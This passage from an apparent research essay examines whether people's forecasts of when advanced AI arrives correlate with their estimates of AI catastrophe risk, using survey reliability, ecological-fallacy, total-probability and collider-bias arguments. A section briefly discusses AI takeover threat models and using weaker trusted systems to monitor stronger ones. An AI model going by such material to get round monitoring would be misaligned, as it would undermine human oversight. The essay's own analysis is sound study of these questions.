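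People who understand others' reasoning may be better forecasters in general, in which case their low estimates deserve more weight. Some evidence links higher reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but no one yet knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low probabilities, so someone who also gave a low one could predict the typical answer well without special insight, while someone who gave 20% would tend to guess too high. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

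None of these explanations requires a difference in timelines. The best predictors may also have expected AI later, which could explain part of the pattern, but this would be hard to establish because so few people gave dates.

### How much could noisy answers hide?

Survey answers measure beliefs imperfectly. If someone who answers 2040 today might have answered 2050 last week, without having learned anything in between, part of their answer is noise. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between people. It ranges from 0, where all the variance is noise, to 1, where none of it is.

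Random noise makes answers more spread out but doesn't make dates and risk estimates move together any more than they did before. Since a correlation compares how far two measures move together with how spread out each one is, noise pulls it towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the dates × reliability of the risk estimates)

The table applies this formula to a true correlation of −0.46. Its last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the observed correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

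| Reliability of dates | Reliability of risk estimates | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.46 | about 35 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.37 | about 55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.25 | about 120 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.14 | about 410 |

The third row shows how a moderate relation between beliefs could produce the summit result. These reliabilities are only illustrations. To measure them, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions twice, a short time apart, and nobody seems to have done this for AI timelines and risk.

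The answers are probably noisy. In the survey after the XPT, more people agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years than gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of superforecasters and 25% of experts agreed that AGI would exist by about 2072 while giving it less than a 50% chance by 2070. The two extra years can hardly explain this inconsistency.

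The superforecasters' AGI forecasts also conflict. They gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Different subsets of people answered these questions, and Bostrom might apply a looser standard, but twenty extra years should have raised the probability. Participants also recalled teammates who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

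Machine-learning authors don't seem to be more consistent. Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent to forecast three specific milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel or doing as well as the best human entrants in a university mathematics competition. Respondents' dates for these milestones didn't correlate significantly with their dates for HLMI (p = 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the test), although one would expect early dates for one to go with early dates for the other. Respondents may have thought the milestones irrelevant to HLMI, but it seems more likely that many of the dates were rough guesses. If people's forecasts of two kinds of AI progress are unrelated, it isn't surprising that their dates are unrelated to their views on whether AI will be good for humanity.

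Risk estimates in ESPAI have a similar problem. In 2023, respondents gave an average probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI would exist. The average answer to the basic question about extinction or disempowerment, which did not include that assumption, was 16%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be. If the change of format raised everyone's answer equally, it would not affect the ranking of respondents or any rank correlation. But people probably reacted to the formats differently, and many had hardly considered the subject before. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest.

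Noise is a less convincing explanation for the summit attendees. To reduce a true correlation of −0.8 to −0.25, both of their answers would need a reliability of about 0.3, so most of the differences between attendees would have to be noise. That is hard to believe of people who think about these questions for a living and have spent years forming a view. Somewhat higher reliabilities are plausible, though. For one attendee, whether manual jobs counted changed the date by one to three years, and the middle half of the group's dates spans only five years. Attendees who read the definition carelessly could have given a noticeably different date than they would have on reflection.

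The formula assumes that errors in the two answers are independent, but someone who fills in a survey in a gloomy mood might give both an earlier date and a higher risk, which would strengthen the observed correlation. Separately, the attendees' narrow range of views might weaken the correlation. Correcting for noise also doesn't make up for a small sample. With the reliabilities in the third row, the corrected interval for the summit survey would run from −0.87 to 0.01, which excludes very little.

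### How many people would settle the question?

If the true correlation in the summit attendees' answers were −0.25, a survey of 59 people would have about a 48% chance of finding a statistically significant result. A survey of that size has an 80% chance only when the correlation is about −0.36 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of −0.15 with the same 80% chance would take about 346 people, more than any study of safety researchers or superforecasters discussed here has had. Finding no significant correlation in one of these groups is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

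ESPAI's 2023 data should contain about 850 people in each date format who answered the HLMI question, nearly all of whom also gave a probability of an extremely bad outcome. That would be enough to detect a correlation of −0.10. The 2024 wave, which AI Impacts describes in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, should have about 490 people in each format if the team assigned questions in the same proportions. Since nearly every respondent answers two questions about extinction-level outcomes, an analyst could also use how closely people's two answers agree as a rough measure of reliability.

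## How can a correlation between groups differ from the correlation inside them?

Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the averages of several groups can fall almost exactly on a line while the people inside each group vary widely. Groups may also differ for reasons unrelated to dates, and those reasons can produce a correlation between the averages that doesn't exist inside any group. The correlation between groups can therefore be strong even when the correlation within them is weak, zero or opposite in sign.

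### Literacy and immigration in 1930

The classic example is from Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 United States census to study foreign birth and illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Across states, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals, it was +0.118, because immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. Robinson's counts imply illiteracy rates of about 9.9% among foreign-born residents and 3.1% among native-born residents. In 2011, Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state figures. The corrected state correlation is −0.46, slightly weaker but still negative.

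The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was relatively literate, as R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* explains. The post includes part of a data set, *forgnlit30*, that covers only white residents. In California, 18.5% of them were foreign-born, and 5.7% of those immigrants were illiterate, about twenty times the rate among native-born whites. In New Mexico, only 3.1% were foreign-born, but 7.7% of native-born whites were illiterate. California therefore had six times New Mexico's share of immigrants but about a sixth of its illiteracy rate, even though California's immigrants were much less literate than its native-born residents.

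Race and schooling also mattered. Goldin's *Illiteracy rate, by race and nativity* lists 1930 rates of 1.6% for native-born whites, 10.8% for foreign-born whites and 16.4% for Black and other non-white residents. Few immigrants settled in the South, where most Black Americans lived and schools were segregated by law. Among white residents alone, the state-level correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy is only −0.21, which suggests that much of Robinson's figure reflects the South's treatment of its Black population.

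Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalysed the same census and found that each state's mix of race and birthplace couldn't account for the differences in illiteracy between states. Laws segregating education had a strong effect on illiteracy, especially among Black residents. So a person's chance of being literate depended on their state as well as their own background. Something similar could happen with forecasts if people who expect AI soon tend to join communities that are worried about AI for other reasons.

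In Robinson's other example, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regions. All three have the same sign, but the regional figure is more than four times the individual one. AI forecasts probably resemble this example more than one in which the sign reverses, because the one published within-group correlation, −0.25 among AI safety leaders, has the same sign as the pattern between groups.

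### Why averages line up so well

A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Averaging within groups removes scatter without changing the slope, so group averages can be more strongly correlated than the individual forecasts within each group.

Suppose three groups each resemble the 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026, except that their average dates are ten years apart. Both within and between groups, a date one year earlier goes with a risk estimate 1.5 percentage points higher. Individual risk estimates vary around this trend with a standard deviation of about 23 points, so the correlation within each group is −0.25. Averaging over 59 people reduces this variation to about 3 points (23.4 divided by √59), while the average risk estimates of neighbouring groups are 15 points apart. The correlation between the groups' average dates and average risk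 estimates would therefore almost always be stronger than −0.95.

In this example, the relation between dates and risk is the same between groups as within them, yet the between-group correlation is very strong and the within-group correlation is weak. Such a gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the relation differs between the two levels. Testing for that requires comparing slopes, meaning how much risk changes per year of difference in dates.

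### How the pooled correlation mixes the two

An exact formula connects the pooled correlation to the other two. Start with one forecaster's date and subtract the average date of everyone in the survey. The difference has two parts:

own date − overall average = (own date − group average) + (group average − overall average)

Risk estimates split in the same way. The covariance of dates and risk is the average, over everyone, of a person's date difference multiplied by their risk difference. Multiplying the two sums gives four terms. Two of these combine a person's distance from their group average with the group's distance from the overall average, and they cancel out, because the members' distances from their own group average always add up to zero. This leaves:

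pooled covariance = between-group covariance + within-group covariance

The same steps split the variance of dates, and the variance of risk estimates, into a part between groups and a part within them. Let a be the share of the variance in dates that lies between groups, and b the corresponding share for risk. If the overall standard deviations are s for dates and u for risk, the standard deviations between groups are s√a and u√b, and those within groups are s√(1 − a) and u√(1 − b). A covariance equals a correlation times the two standard deviations, so:

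pooled r × s × u = r(between) × s√a × u√b + r(within) × s√(1 − a) × u√(1 − b)

Dividing both sides by s × u gives:

pooled r = r(between) × √(a × b) + r(within) × √((1 − a)(1 − b))

Here r(between) is the correlation between group averages, weighted by group size, and r(within) is the correlation between people's deviations from their own group's averages. Robinson published essentially this equation, rearranged to give the between-group correlation, but omitted the proof for lack of space.

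Robinson calculated his individual correlation of +0.118 for the whole country without regard to state, so it is pooled, although *Elliptical Insights* (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013) describes it as a within-group correlation. Since the between-state term in the formula is negative, the correlation inside states must have been higher.

Suppose half the variance in forecast dates and 40% of the variance in risk estimates lie between groups (a = 0.5, b = 0.4), and the between-group correlation is −0.95. If dates and risk are uncorrelated within the groups, the pooled correlation is −0.95 × √0.2, or about −0.42. If the within-group correlation is −0.25, the pooled correlation is about −0.56. An analyst who ignored group membership might report a moderate relation in either case and could not tell which case applied.

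These twelve invented forecasters show the first case, with almost the same values of a and b:

| Group | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 | Forecaster 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2032, 24% | 2032, 48% | 2048, 24% | 2048, 48% | 2040, 36% |
| B | 2042, 7% | 2042, 31% | 2058, 7% | 2058, 31% | 2050, 19% |
| C | 2052, 2% | 2052, 26% | 2068, 2% | 2068, 26% | 2060, 14% |

Inside each group, the two people with the early date give the same pair of risk estimates as the two with the late date. A person's date therefore doesn't predict how worried they are compared with their colleagues, and the within-group correlation is zero. The correlation between the group averages is −0.95, and the correlation across all twelve people is −0.42. Without group A, the correlation among the remaining eight people weakens to −0.11.

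The farther apart the groups are, the more the between-group correlation affects the pooled correlation. If only 10% of the variance in each answer lay between groups, the between-group correlation would have a weight of 0.1 and the within-group correlation a weight of 0.9. The same between-group correlation of −0.95 would then contribute only −0.095 to the pooled correlation.

The pooled correlation alone does not determine the between-group and within-group correlations. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, a pooled correlation of −0.42 could also come from groups whose averages are unrelated and whose members' answers correlate at −0.78. The pooled correlation can even be weaker than both the between-group and within-group correlations. If both were −0.5, but 90% of the variance in dates and only 10% of the variance in risk lay between groups, the pooled correlation would be −0.3. The pooled slope,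 by contrast, always lies between the within-group and between-group slopes, as Friendly, Monette and Fox note.

### What can a handful of groups prove?

Two groups are almost no evidence of a general pattern. A straight line passes through any two points, so the correlation between two groups is always +1 or −1 unless they tie on one of the measures. The correlation between the AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT is −1, but two groups picked at random would show the same correlation half the time. Comparing that −1 with the summit's −0.25 greatly exaggerates the contrast.

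The size of the gap is more informative than the correlation. In the XPT, the groups' timelines differed by 14 years and their probabilities of extinction by 2.6 percentage points, or about 0.2 points per year. The slope among the summit attendees was much steeper, at about 1.5 points per year, even though their correlation was "weak" and the XPT's was "perfect". This comparison is rough because the summit question also covered disempowerment, and it depends on the scale. The XPT gap is steeper in proportional terms, since an eightfold difference in probability over 14 years is about 16% per year, while 1.5 points is 6% of the summit's median estimate of 25%.

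Three groups aren't much better, since they would fall into the expected order one time in six even if dates and risk were unrelated. A correlation of 0.95 or stronger, positive or negative, would turn up about one time in five if the averages were independent and roughly normally distributed. Statistical significance at the usual 5% level requires a correlation stronger than about 0.997 with three groups, 0.95 with four and 0.88 with five. The correlation in the invented example above would not be significant, even though the group averages line up neatly.

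An analyst could get more groups by splitting the existing ones, such as dividing machine-learning authors by country. However, the new groups wouldn't be fully independent, since people in the same field read the same papers and respond to the same news. The correlation would also depend on where the analyst drew the boundaries. Robinson's correlation for race rose from 0.773 to 0.946 when he grouped the same people by region instead of by state.

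Grouping can hide a correlation as well as exaggerate one. The R-bloggers post simulates 1,000 people and two variables that correlate at 0.86 across individuals. When the people are sorted into twenty groups by a hidden third factor, the group averages correlate at only 0.15. Random assignment would have tended to give the averages the same correlation as the individuals, with extra noise because there are few groups. Forecasters don't join the AI safety field at random, so the correlation between the groups compared here may differ from the correlation among individuals.

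### When do group averages reveal the individual relation?

The condition, which the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh set out in 1978, is that the group's average must have no effect of its own once the individual's value is known. For forecasts, this means that if you already know when someone expects advanced AI, knowing their group's average date doesn't help you predict their risk estimate.

One can see why by writing a person's risk estimate as:

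risk = constant + c × own date + d × group's average date + individual variation

Everyone in a group has the same group average date, so the within-group slope is c. When each group is averaged, "own date" becomes the group's average date and individual variation averages out, so the between-group slope is c + d. The two slopes are equal only if d is zero. In the invented table, the between-group slope is −1.1 percentage points per year and the within-group slope is zero, so the entire between-group slope comes from d.

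The word "effect" is a little misleading because d can represent anything associated with the average, even if the average itself has no influence. In 1930, large immigrant populations were more common in states where more native-born Americans could read, but they didn't cause the higher literacy. Similarly, a group's early average date might go with a shared belief that AI systems are hard to control, and that belief could raise every member's risk estimate, whatever their own date.

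Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give a modern version of the condition for estimating how different kinds of people behave from area-level data: after adjusting for other measured characteristics, the average behaviour of each kind of person must not depend on how common that kind is in the area. They illustrate its failure with the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran on a segregationist platform. Only 0.3% of Black voters surveyed in the former Confederate states reported voting for him, and his support among white voters was higher where more of their neighbours were Black. In North Carolina, he did best in counties with more Black residents, which could wrongly suggest that Black voters supported him. In South Carolina, he did worse in such counties, so a reader would have been right, but largely by luck,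 to infer from the county figures that Black voters did not support him.

Statistical methods can adjust for some differences between groups, but only if the relevant differences are measured well. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on election data with known answers, and all tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, takes Robinson's basic lesson to be that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations.

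Group data alone also can't show whether the condition holds. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) explains that fitting the standard regression to group averages always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the explanatory variable, because the method forces them to be. An analyst therefore can't use those errors to tell whether the slope is badly biased. Testing the condition requires individual answers, which would let an analyst estimate separate slopes within and between groups.

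A direct test would compare people from different groups who give the same date. If a safety researcher and a superforecaster who both expect AGI in 2040 typically gave the same risk estimate, group averages would be a fair guide to individuals. The XPT gives some reason to doubt that they would, since AI experts reported higher risk than superforecasters even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. This comparison isn't decisive, because two people who assume AGI by 2070 can still expect it decades apart.

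### Simpson's paradox and the reverse error

People often confuse the ecological fallacy with Simpson's paradox, in which a relation across all individuals reverses inside every group (some writers also include cases where it disappears). Friendly, Monette and Fox illustrate the paradox with measurements of iris flowers. Across all the flowers, longer sepals are slightly narrower, but within each species, longer sepals are wider. The species with longer sepals on average tend to have narrower ones, which reverses the overall correlation.

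Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data about individuals, and anyone who knows each individual's group can see it. The ecological fallacy is a mistake in reasoning that can occur even when the correlation doesn't reverse. For example, someone who inferred from Robinson's regional figure of 0.946 that race and illiteracy were almost perfectly correlated among individuals would get the sign right but greatly overestimate the strength of the correlation.

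Simpson's paradox could also occur in forecasts. With the earlier values (a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and a between-group correlation of −0.95), if people with earlier dates were somewhat less worried than others in their own group, giving a within-group correlation of +0.3, the pooled correlation would still be about −0.26. In a survey that mixed the groups, earlier dates would therefore go with more worry. The within-group correlation would have to exceed about +0.78 before the pooled correlation turned positive. No published survey shows this pattern for AI forecasts, but the pooled results can't rule it out.

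The reverse error, called the atomistic or individualistic fallacy, is to infer a relation between groups from a relation among individuals. Friendly, Monette and Fox imagine that, within each country, people with higher incomes are less likely to die of heart disease. Richer countries could still have more deaths from heart disease if their populations eat more fast food and red meat.

Most AI safety researchers might be worried because almost all of them expect AGI within a decade or so, even if disagreeing over 2031 or 2036 makes little difference to anyone's risk estimate. Someone would make this error by arguing that the researchers' early dates can't explain their worry because dates and risk seem unrelated among machine-learning authors.

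## Why might an earlier date for advanced AI raise a person's estimate of risk?

An earlier date can raise a person's risk estimate in two ways. It leaves more years for a catastrophe to happen between AI's arrival and the deadline in the question, such as 2100, and it leaves less time for safety research and regulation before AI arrives. The first effect matters a lot for someone who doubts that advanced AI will arrive this century, but hardly at all for someone who is sure it will arrive by 2040. Dates and risk estimates should therefore be only weakly correlated in a group whose members all expect advanced AI soon, even if dates do influence the estimates.

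### Risk as a sum over arrival dates

Someone who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive can divide the future into periods, estimate the risk for each one, and weight each estimate by the probability of arrival in that period:

risk by 2100 = sum over all periods of P(arrival in the period) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given arrival in the period)

This is the law of total probability, so it holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, whatever they believe about AI. The term for arrivals after 2100 is zero if only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe. Few people calculate this sum explicitly, but elifland (2022) did so in *Forecasting thread*. The five periods added up to 50.45%, close to an original guess of about 50%.

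The conditional risk in the formula has two parts:

P(catastrophe by 2100, given arrival) = P(catastrophe ever, given arrival) × P(it happens by 2100, given arrival and that it ever happens)

Preparation affects the first part, and exposure affects the second. An earlier timeline also increases exposure by shifting some of the probability of AI's arrival from after 2100 to before it.

Suppose Ana and Ben both think that advanced AI will arrive eventually, and they agree about how dangerous it would be at any given date. They disagree only about when it will arrive:

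| Arrival | Ana | Ben | Catastrophe ever | Share of that risk before 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 2041–2070 | 20% | 30% | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 2071–2100 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After 2100 | 5% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Ana's risk estimate for 2100 is 17.25% and Ben's is 7.5%, a gap of 9.75 percentage points. If preparation made no difference and the eventual risk were 20% for every arrival date, their estimates would be 18.5% and 10%, so exposure alone would produce a gap of 8.5 points. If the question had no deadline, their estimates would be 18% and 12.5%, so preparation alone would produce a gap of 5.5 points. These two gaps add up to more than 9.75 points because the effects overlap: the deadline already excludes arrivals after 2100 from Ben's estimate, so preparation can't reduce their contribution further.

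### When exposure matters

If the risk by 2100 is the same for every arrival date this century, someone who raises their probability of arrival by 2100 from 50% to 90% should multiply their risk estimate by 1.8. An earlier date would not raise the estimate of someone who is already certain that AI will arrive by 2040.

An earlier date still adds a few years in which something could go wrong, but these usually add little to that person's estimate of the risk. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of ever causing a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe comes ten years after arrival on average, with a constant chance each year. The share of the risk that falls before 2100 is then 1 − e^(−n/10), where n is the number of years between arrival and 2100. Moving the arrival from 2040 to 2030 raises the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 from 19.95% to 19.98%. The effect is larger for dates near 2100, and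 a move from 2090 to 2080 raises the risk from 12.6% to 17.3%.

The length of exposure matters somewhat more for slow dangers, such as a gradual loss of human control. If the average delay between the arrival of advanced AI and a catastrophe is 50 years, moving the arrival from 2040 to 2030 raises the risk from 14.0% to 15.1%.

The milestone also matters, because a person can expect very capable AI soon and dangerous AI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. For the sceptics, most of the danger would still come after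 2100, even if very capable AI arrived well before then.

Their longer-range forecasts fit this explanation. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40%, a much narrower gap than in their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. However, the thousand-year question also covered major population declines and very low well-being, so the longer period can't fully explain the smaller gap.

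### Why less preparation could mean more danger

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, governments have adopted little AI, no binding international agreements cover transformative AI, and the American government has made no major investment in AI safety research. In the later worlds, people have had more warning and 8 or 18 more years to make progress in fields such as cybersecurity.

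If advanced AI arrived later, more people and money would probably also be working on the problem. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, may also be shorter if advanced AI arrives soon. Forethought thinks the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect critical infrastructure from them. These methods work less well if each generation of AI is far more capable than the last. Forethought concludes that takeover risk is quite likely lower if advanced AI arrives later, but doesn't estimate by how much.

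How much an earlier date raises someone's estimate of risk should depend on how hard they think it is to make AI safe. A few more years hardly matter if ordinary safety work is enough, or if nothing could work. In elifland's forecast, the 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe consists of 10% for worlds where AI is fairly easy to make safe, 20% for worlds where researchers succeed mainly through hard technical work, and 20% for worlds where they also need a lot of help from governance. Timelines matter most in the worlds that depend on technical work. Extra time helps governance only slightly, because the companies or countries leading the race by then might care less about safety.

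### How strong should the correlation be?

Exposure hardly matters for most of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, because they expect AGI so soon. Suppose each year of delay allows more preparation and so lowers a respondent's risk estimate by half a percentage point, roughly the rate that elifland's figures imply. The standard deviations of their answers were about 4 years for AGI timelines and 24 percentage points for risk, so the correlation would be about −0.08 (−0.5 × 4 ÷ 24). A survey would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

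With the same effect per year and the same spread of risk estimates, a group whose dates had a standard deviation of 20 years would show a correlation of about −0.42. People with similar timelines should therefore show a weak correlation whether or not timelines affect their risk estimates. The summit organisers reported a correlation of −0.25, which is stronger than the −0.08 in this example, although the margin of error easily includes that value.

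Surveys also lose information by asking for a single date. Two people could both give AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, while one gives it a 95% chance by 2100 and the other 60%. If both think AI arriving this century would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, their overall risk estimates for the century would be 19% and 12%. In the survey data, they would appear to have identical timelines but disagree about how dangerous AI is.

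### Could AI be safer if it came sooner?

Some people think that early AI would be less dangerous, which would lead them to pair earlier dates with lower estimates of risk. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave one version of this view in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", where he argued that a slow takeoff would give AI a larger impact on the world sooner. Weaker systems would transform the economy and speed up research before anyone built a superhuman one. Short timelines might then go with gradual change, which gives society more chances to notice problems and fix them.

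In a 2021 commentary on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, objected that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable isn't fixed. People who believe in slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later calendar date than people who believe in fast takeoff.

Both claims can be true because they make different comparisons. If the difficulty of building superhuman AI is held fixed, useful early systems speed up research and make it arrive sooner. But nobody knows how difficult it is, and if each improvement is harder to make, AI will arrive later and advance more gradually. Forethought adds that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated earliest, so an early takeoff is more likely to be fast.

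A forecaster who is unsure about difficulty should therefore usually expect short timelines to go with fast takeoff. According to *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Christiano expected both longer timelines and a smoother takeoff, and "slow" in this debate means smooth, not necessarily long in calendar time.

A better argument for early AI being safer is that it would probably resemble systems researchers already understand. Developers first train today's models on human text, which gives the models a detailed grasp of human values and may make it easier to train them to act on those values. Instilling human goals would be much harder in a system that had learned only by playing strategy games such as *StarCraft*. Forethought finds this the most convincing reason to expect less takeover risk on short timelines, but still thinks the reasons to expect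 more risk are stronger. The argument also assumes that whatever replaces current methods would be harder to control, when it could be easier.

Another argument is that if developers delay advanced AI while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, they may eventually have far more computing power than they need to build it. This surplus, known as a compute overhang, could let them scale up very suddenly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many people there considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly for this reason.

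Christiano has described the trade-off with rough numbers. If faster progress takes away a year now but gives back half a year later, it breaks even only if time near the arrival of dangerous AI is twice as valuable as time now. In 2023 he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance. Conjecture, an AI safety company, takes a harder line in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), arguing that speeding up AGI should require much stronger evidence than people commonly assume.

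Early investment may also not slow takeoff. In the model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, more investment makes takeoff significantly faster on short timelines, because investment hasn't yet reached its maximum when takeoff starts. On long timelines it already has, so investing earlier doesn't change the top speed.

The overhang argument is more relevant to whether companies should pause than to how survey answers should correlate. If everyone stopped work for ten years, unused computing power would accumulate. But many people who give later dates presumably believe AI will take ten more years because it requires more computing power than anyone has today, in which case an unused surplus need not build up.

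Delay could also increase risks other than AI takeover. Two contributors to Forethought's note guessed the chance of a catastrophe such as a major war or an engineered pandemic over roughly the next century, assuming that neither an AI takeover nor an extreme concentration of power occurs. One put it at 3% if full automation of AI research comes by 2027 and 5% if it comes by 2045, and the other at 1.5% and 4.5%. Their main reason was that the world would spend longer in a dangerous period without superintelligent AI to help with defence. They called some of these numbers "illegible guesses", but the increase with delay matters for surveys that count AI-assisted pandemics as AI catastrophes.

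Even someone who accepts these arguments may report more risk with an earlier date. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the eventual risk is 10% if AI arrives by 2040, 15% if it arrives between 2041 and 2070, and 20% after that. With the same exposure as before, Ana's estimate for 2100 is 10.5% and Ben's is still 7.5%, because he gives AI a large chance of arriving after 2100. Among people who are all sure that AI will arrive by 2040, exposure would matter too little to offset the effect of preparation, and those with earlier dates would report less risk. If half of such a group thought early AI was safer and half thought it was more dangerous, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation in the group even though every member's risk estimate depended on their timeline.

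### When worry comes first

Worry could also affect timelines. Someone who fears AI has a reason to follow the field closely, and may shorten their timeline after seeing several surprising advances. Someone who isn't worried may have settled on a distant date years ago and never revisited it. In this case, the worried person's date might well be better informed.

Worried people may also accept arguments for early dates too easily, because an early date makes their concern seem urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests motivated reasoning as one possible reason its 22 participants converged so little. A reader of the results argued that the two groups face unequal pressure, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting that they had underestimated the risk. The concerned participants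 also put more trust in arguments with many steps, but that habit could lead someone to expect both early dates and high risk without either belief affecting the other.

The same study provides some evidence that people can pay close attention to AI without becoming worried. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, but the sceptics' median estimate of existential risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics did this work as part of a research project, so the result doesn't rule out that worry leads people to follow AI in the first place.

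Someone who expects frightening AI accidents may also expect governments to restrict AI development in response, and so give a later date for AGI. This reasoning would weaken the usual negative correlation, or reverse it if enough people shared it.

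## Can the way groups form and think produce the pattern without a link between the beliefs?

The pattern can arise without a link between the beliefs. A field may attract people who already expect AI soon and already fear it, its members may pick up both views from one another, or general pessimism may affect their answers to both questions. In each case, the group would give earlier dates and higher risk estimates than outsiders, even if nobody's timeline affected their risk estimate. The evidence for all three explanations is mostly indirect, but they often predict different correlations within a group, so a better survey could help distinguish them.

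### Who joins the field

Suppose that in a large population, how soon people expect advanced AI is unrelated to how dangerous they think it is. Each person has a nearness score, which is higher for an earlier date, and a risk score. Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the population average and follow bell curves. Suppose also that the 10% of people with the highest sum of the two scores go to work in AI safety.

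The sum of two unrelated scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top tenth of a bell curve starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so joining takes a total of at least 1.81 (1.28 × 1.41). The average within the top tenth is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, or a total of 2.48. Each score contributes half of this on average, so members average 1.24 standard deviations above the population mean on both. A survey comparing members with everyone else would find that members gave earlier dates and were more worried.

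Inside the group, though, members with nearer dates tend to report less risk. Someone with an average date can join only with a risk score above 1.81, and such members have an average risk score of about 2.2. Someone whose nearness score is 2 can join with a risk score as low as −0.19, and such members have an average risk score of about 0.7.

The correlation between the two scores can be calculated from the variances of their sum and difference. Selection cuts the variance of the sum from 2 to 0.34, because all members have high totals, but leaves the variance of the difference at 2. Subtracting the second variance from the first and dividing by four gives the covariance of the scores, −0.415. Adding the two variances and dividing by four gives the variance of each score, 0.585. The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, or −0.71. With timelines counted as dates, it is +0.71.

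This is called collider bias because two causes (the beliefs) converge on one effect (joining). Looking only at people who joined creates a correlation between the causes. It is also called Berkson's bias, after the statistician whom *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits with identifying it in the 1940s. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) gives the example of a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Even if the two talents are unrelated in the population, they will be negatively correlated among the college's students, since anyone who got in with mediocre grades must be a good athlete.

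Whether someone joins a field depends on their skills, job offers and perhaps friends who already work there, as well as on the two beliefs. The table shows what happens when such other factors, unrelated to either belief, account for part of the variation in who joins. Its last column assumes that the beliefs have a correlation of −0.5 in the population.

| Share of variation in joining due to the two beliefs | Members' average on each score, if the beliefs are unrelated | Correlation of dates and risk among members, if the beliefs are unrelated | Same correlation, if it is −0.5 in the population |
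|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.24 | +0.71 | +0.33 |
| 50% | 0.88 | +0.26 | −0.27 |
| 20% | 0.55 | +0.09 | −0.43 |

When beliefs account for half of the variation, a population correlation of −0.5 shrinks to −0.27 among members, so selection can hide much of a real link as well as create a false one. The result is close to the −0.25 among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, but other assumptions would give the same figure, so the match doesn't prove that selection explains the survey result.

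Selecting on the sum is also debatable, because it lets great worry make up for a distant expected date. Perhaps someone who expects AI in 2029 but thinks it harmless goes to work for an AI company instead, and someone who expects dangerous AI in 2150 works on something more urgent. If joining required a person to be in roughly the top third on each score separately, a tenth of the population would still qualify. Members would average about 1.13 on both scores, but the scores would be uncorrelated among them. This kind of selection produces a large difference between groups without any link between the beliefs.

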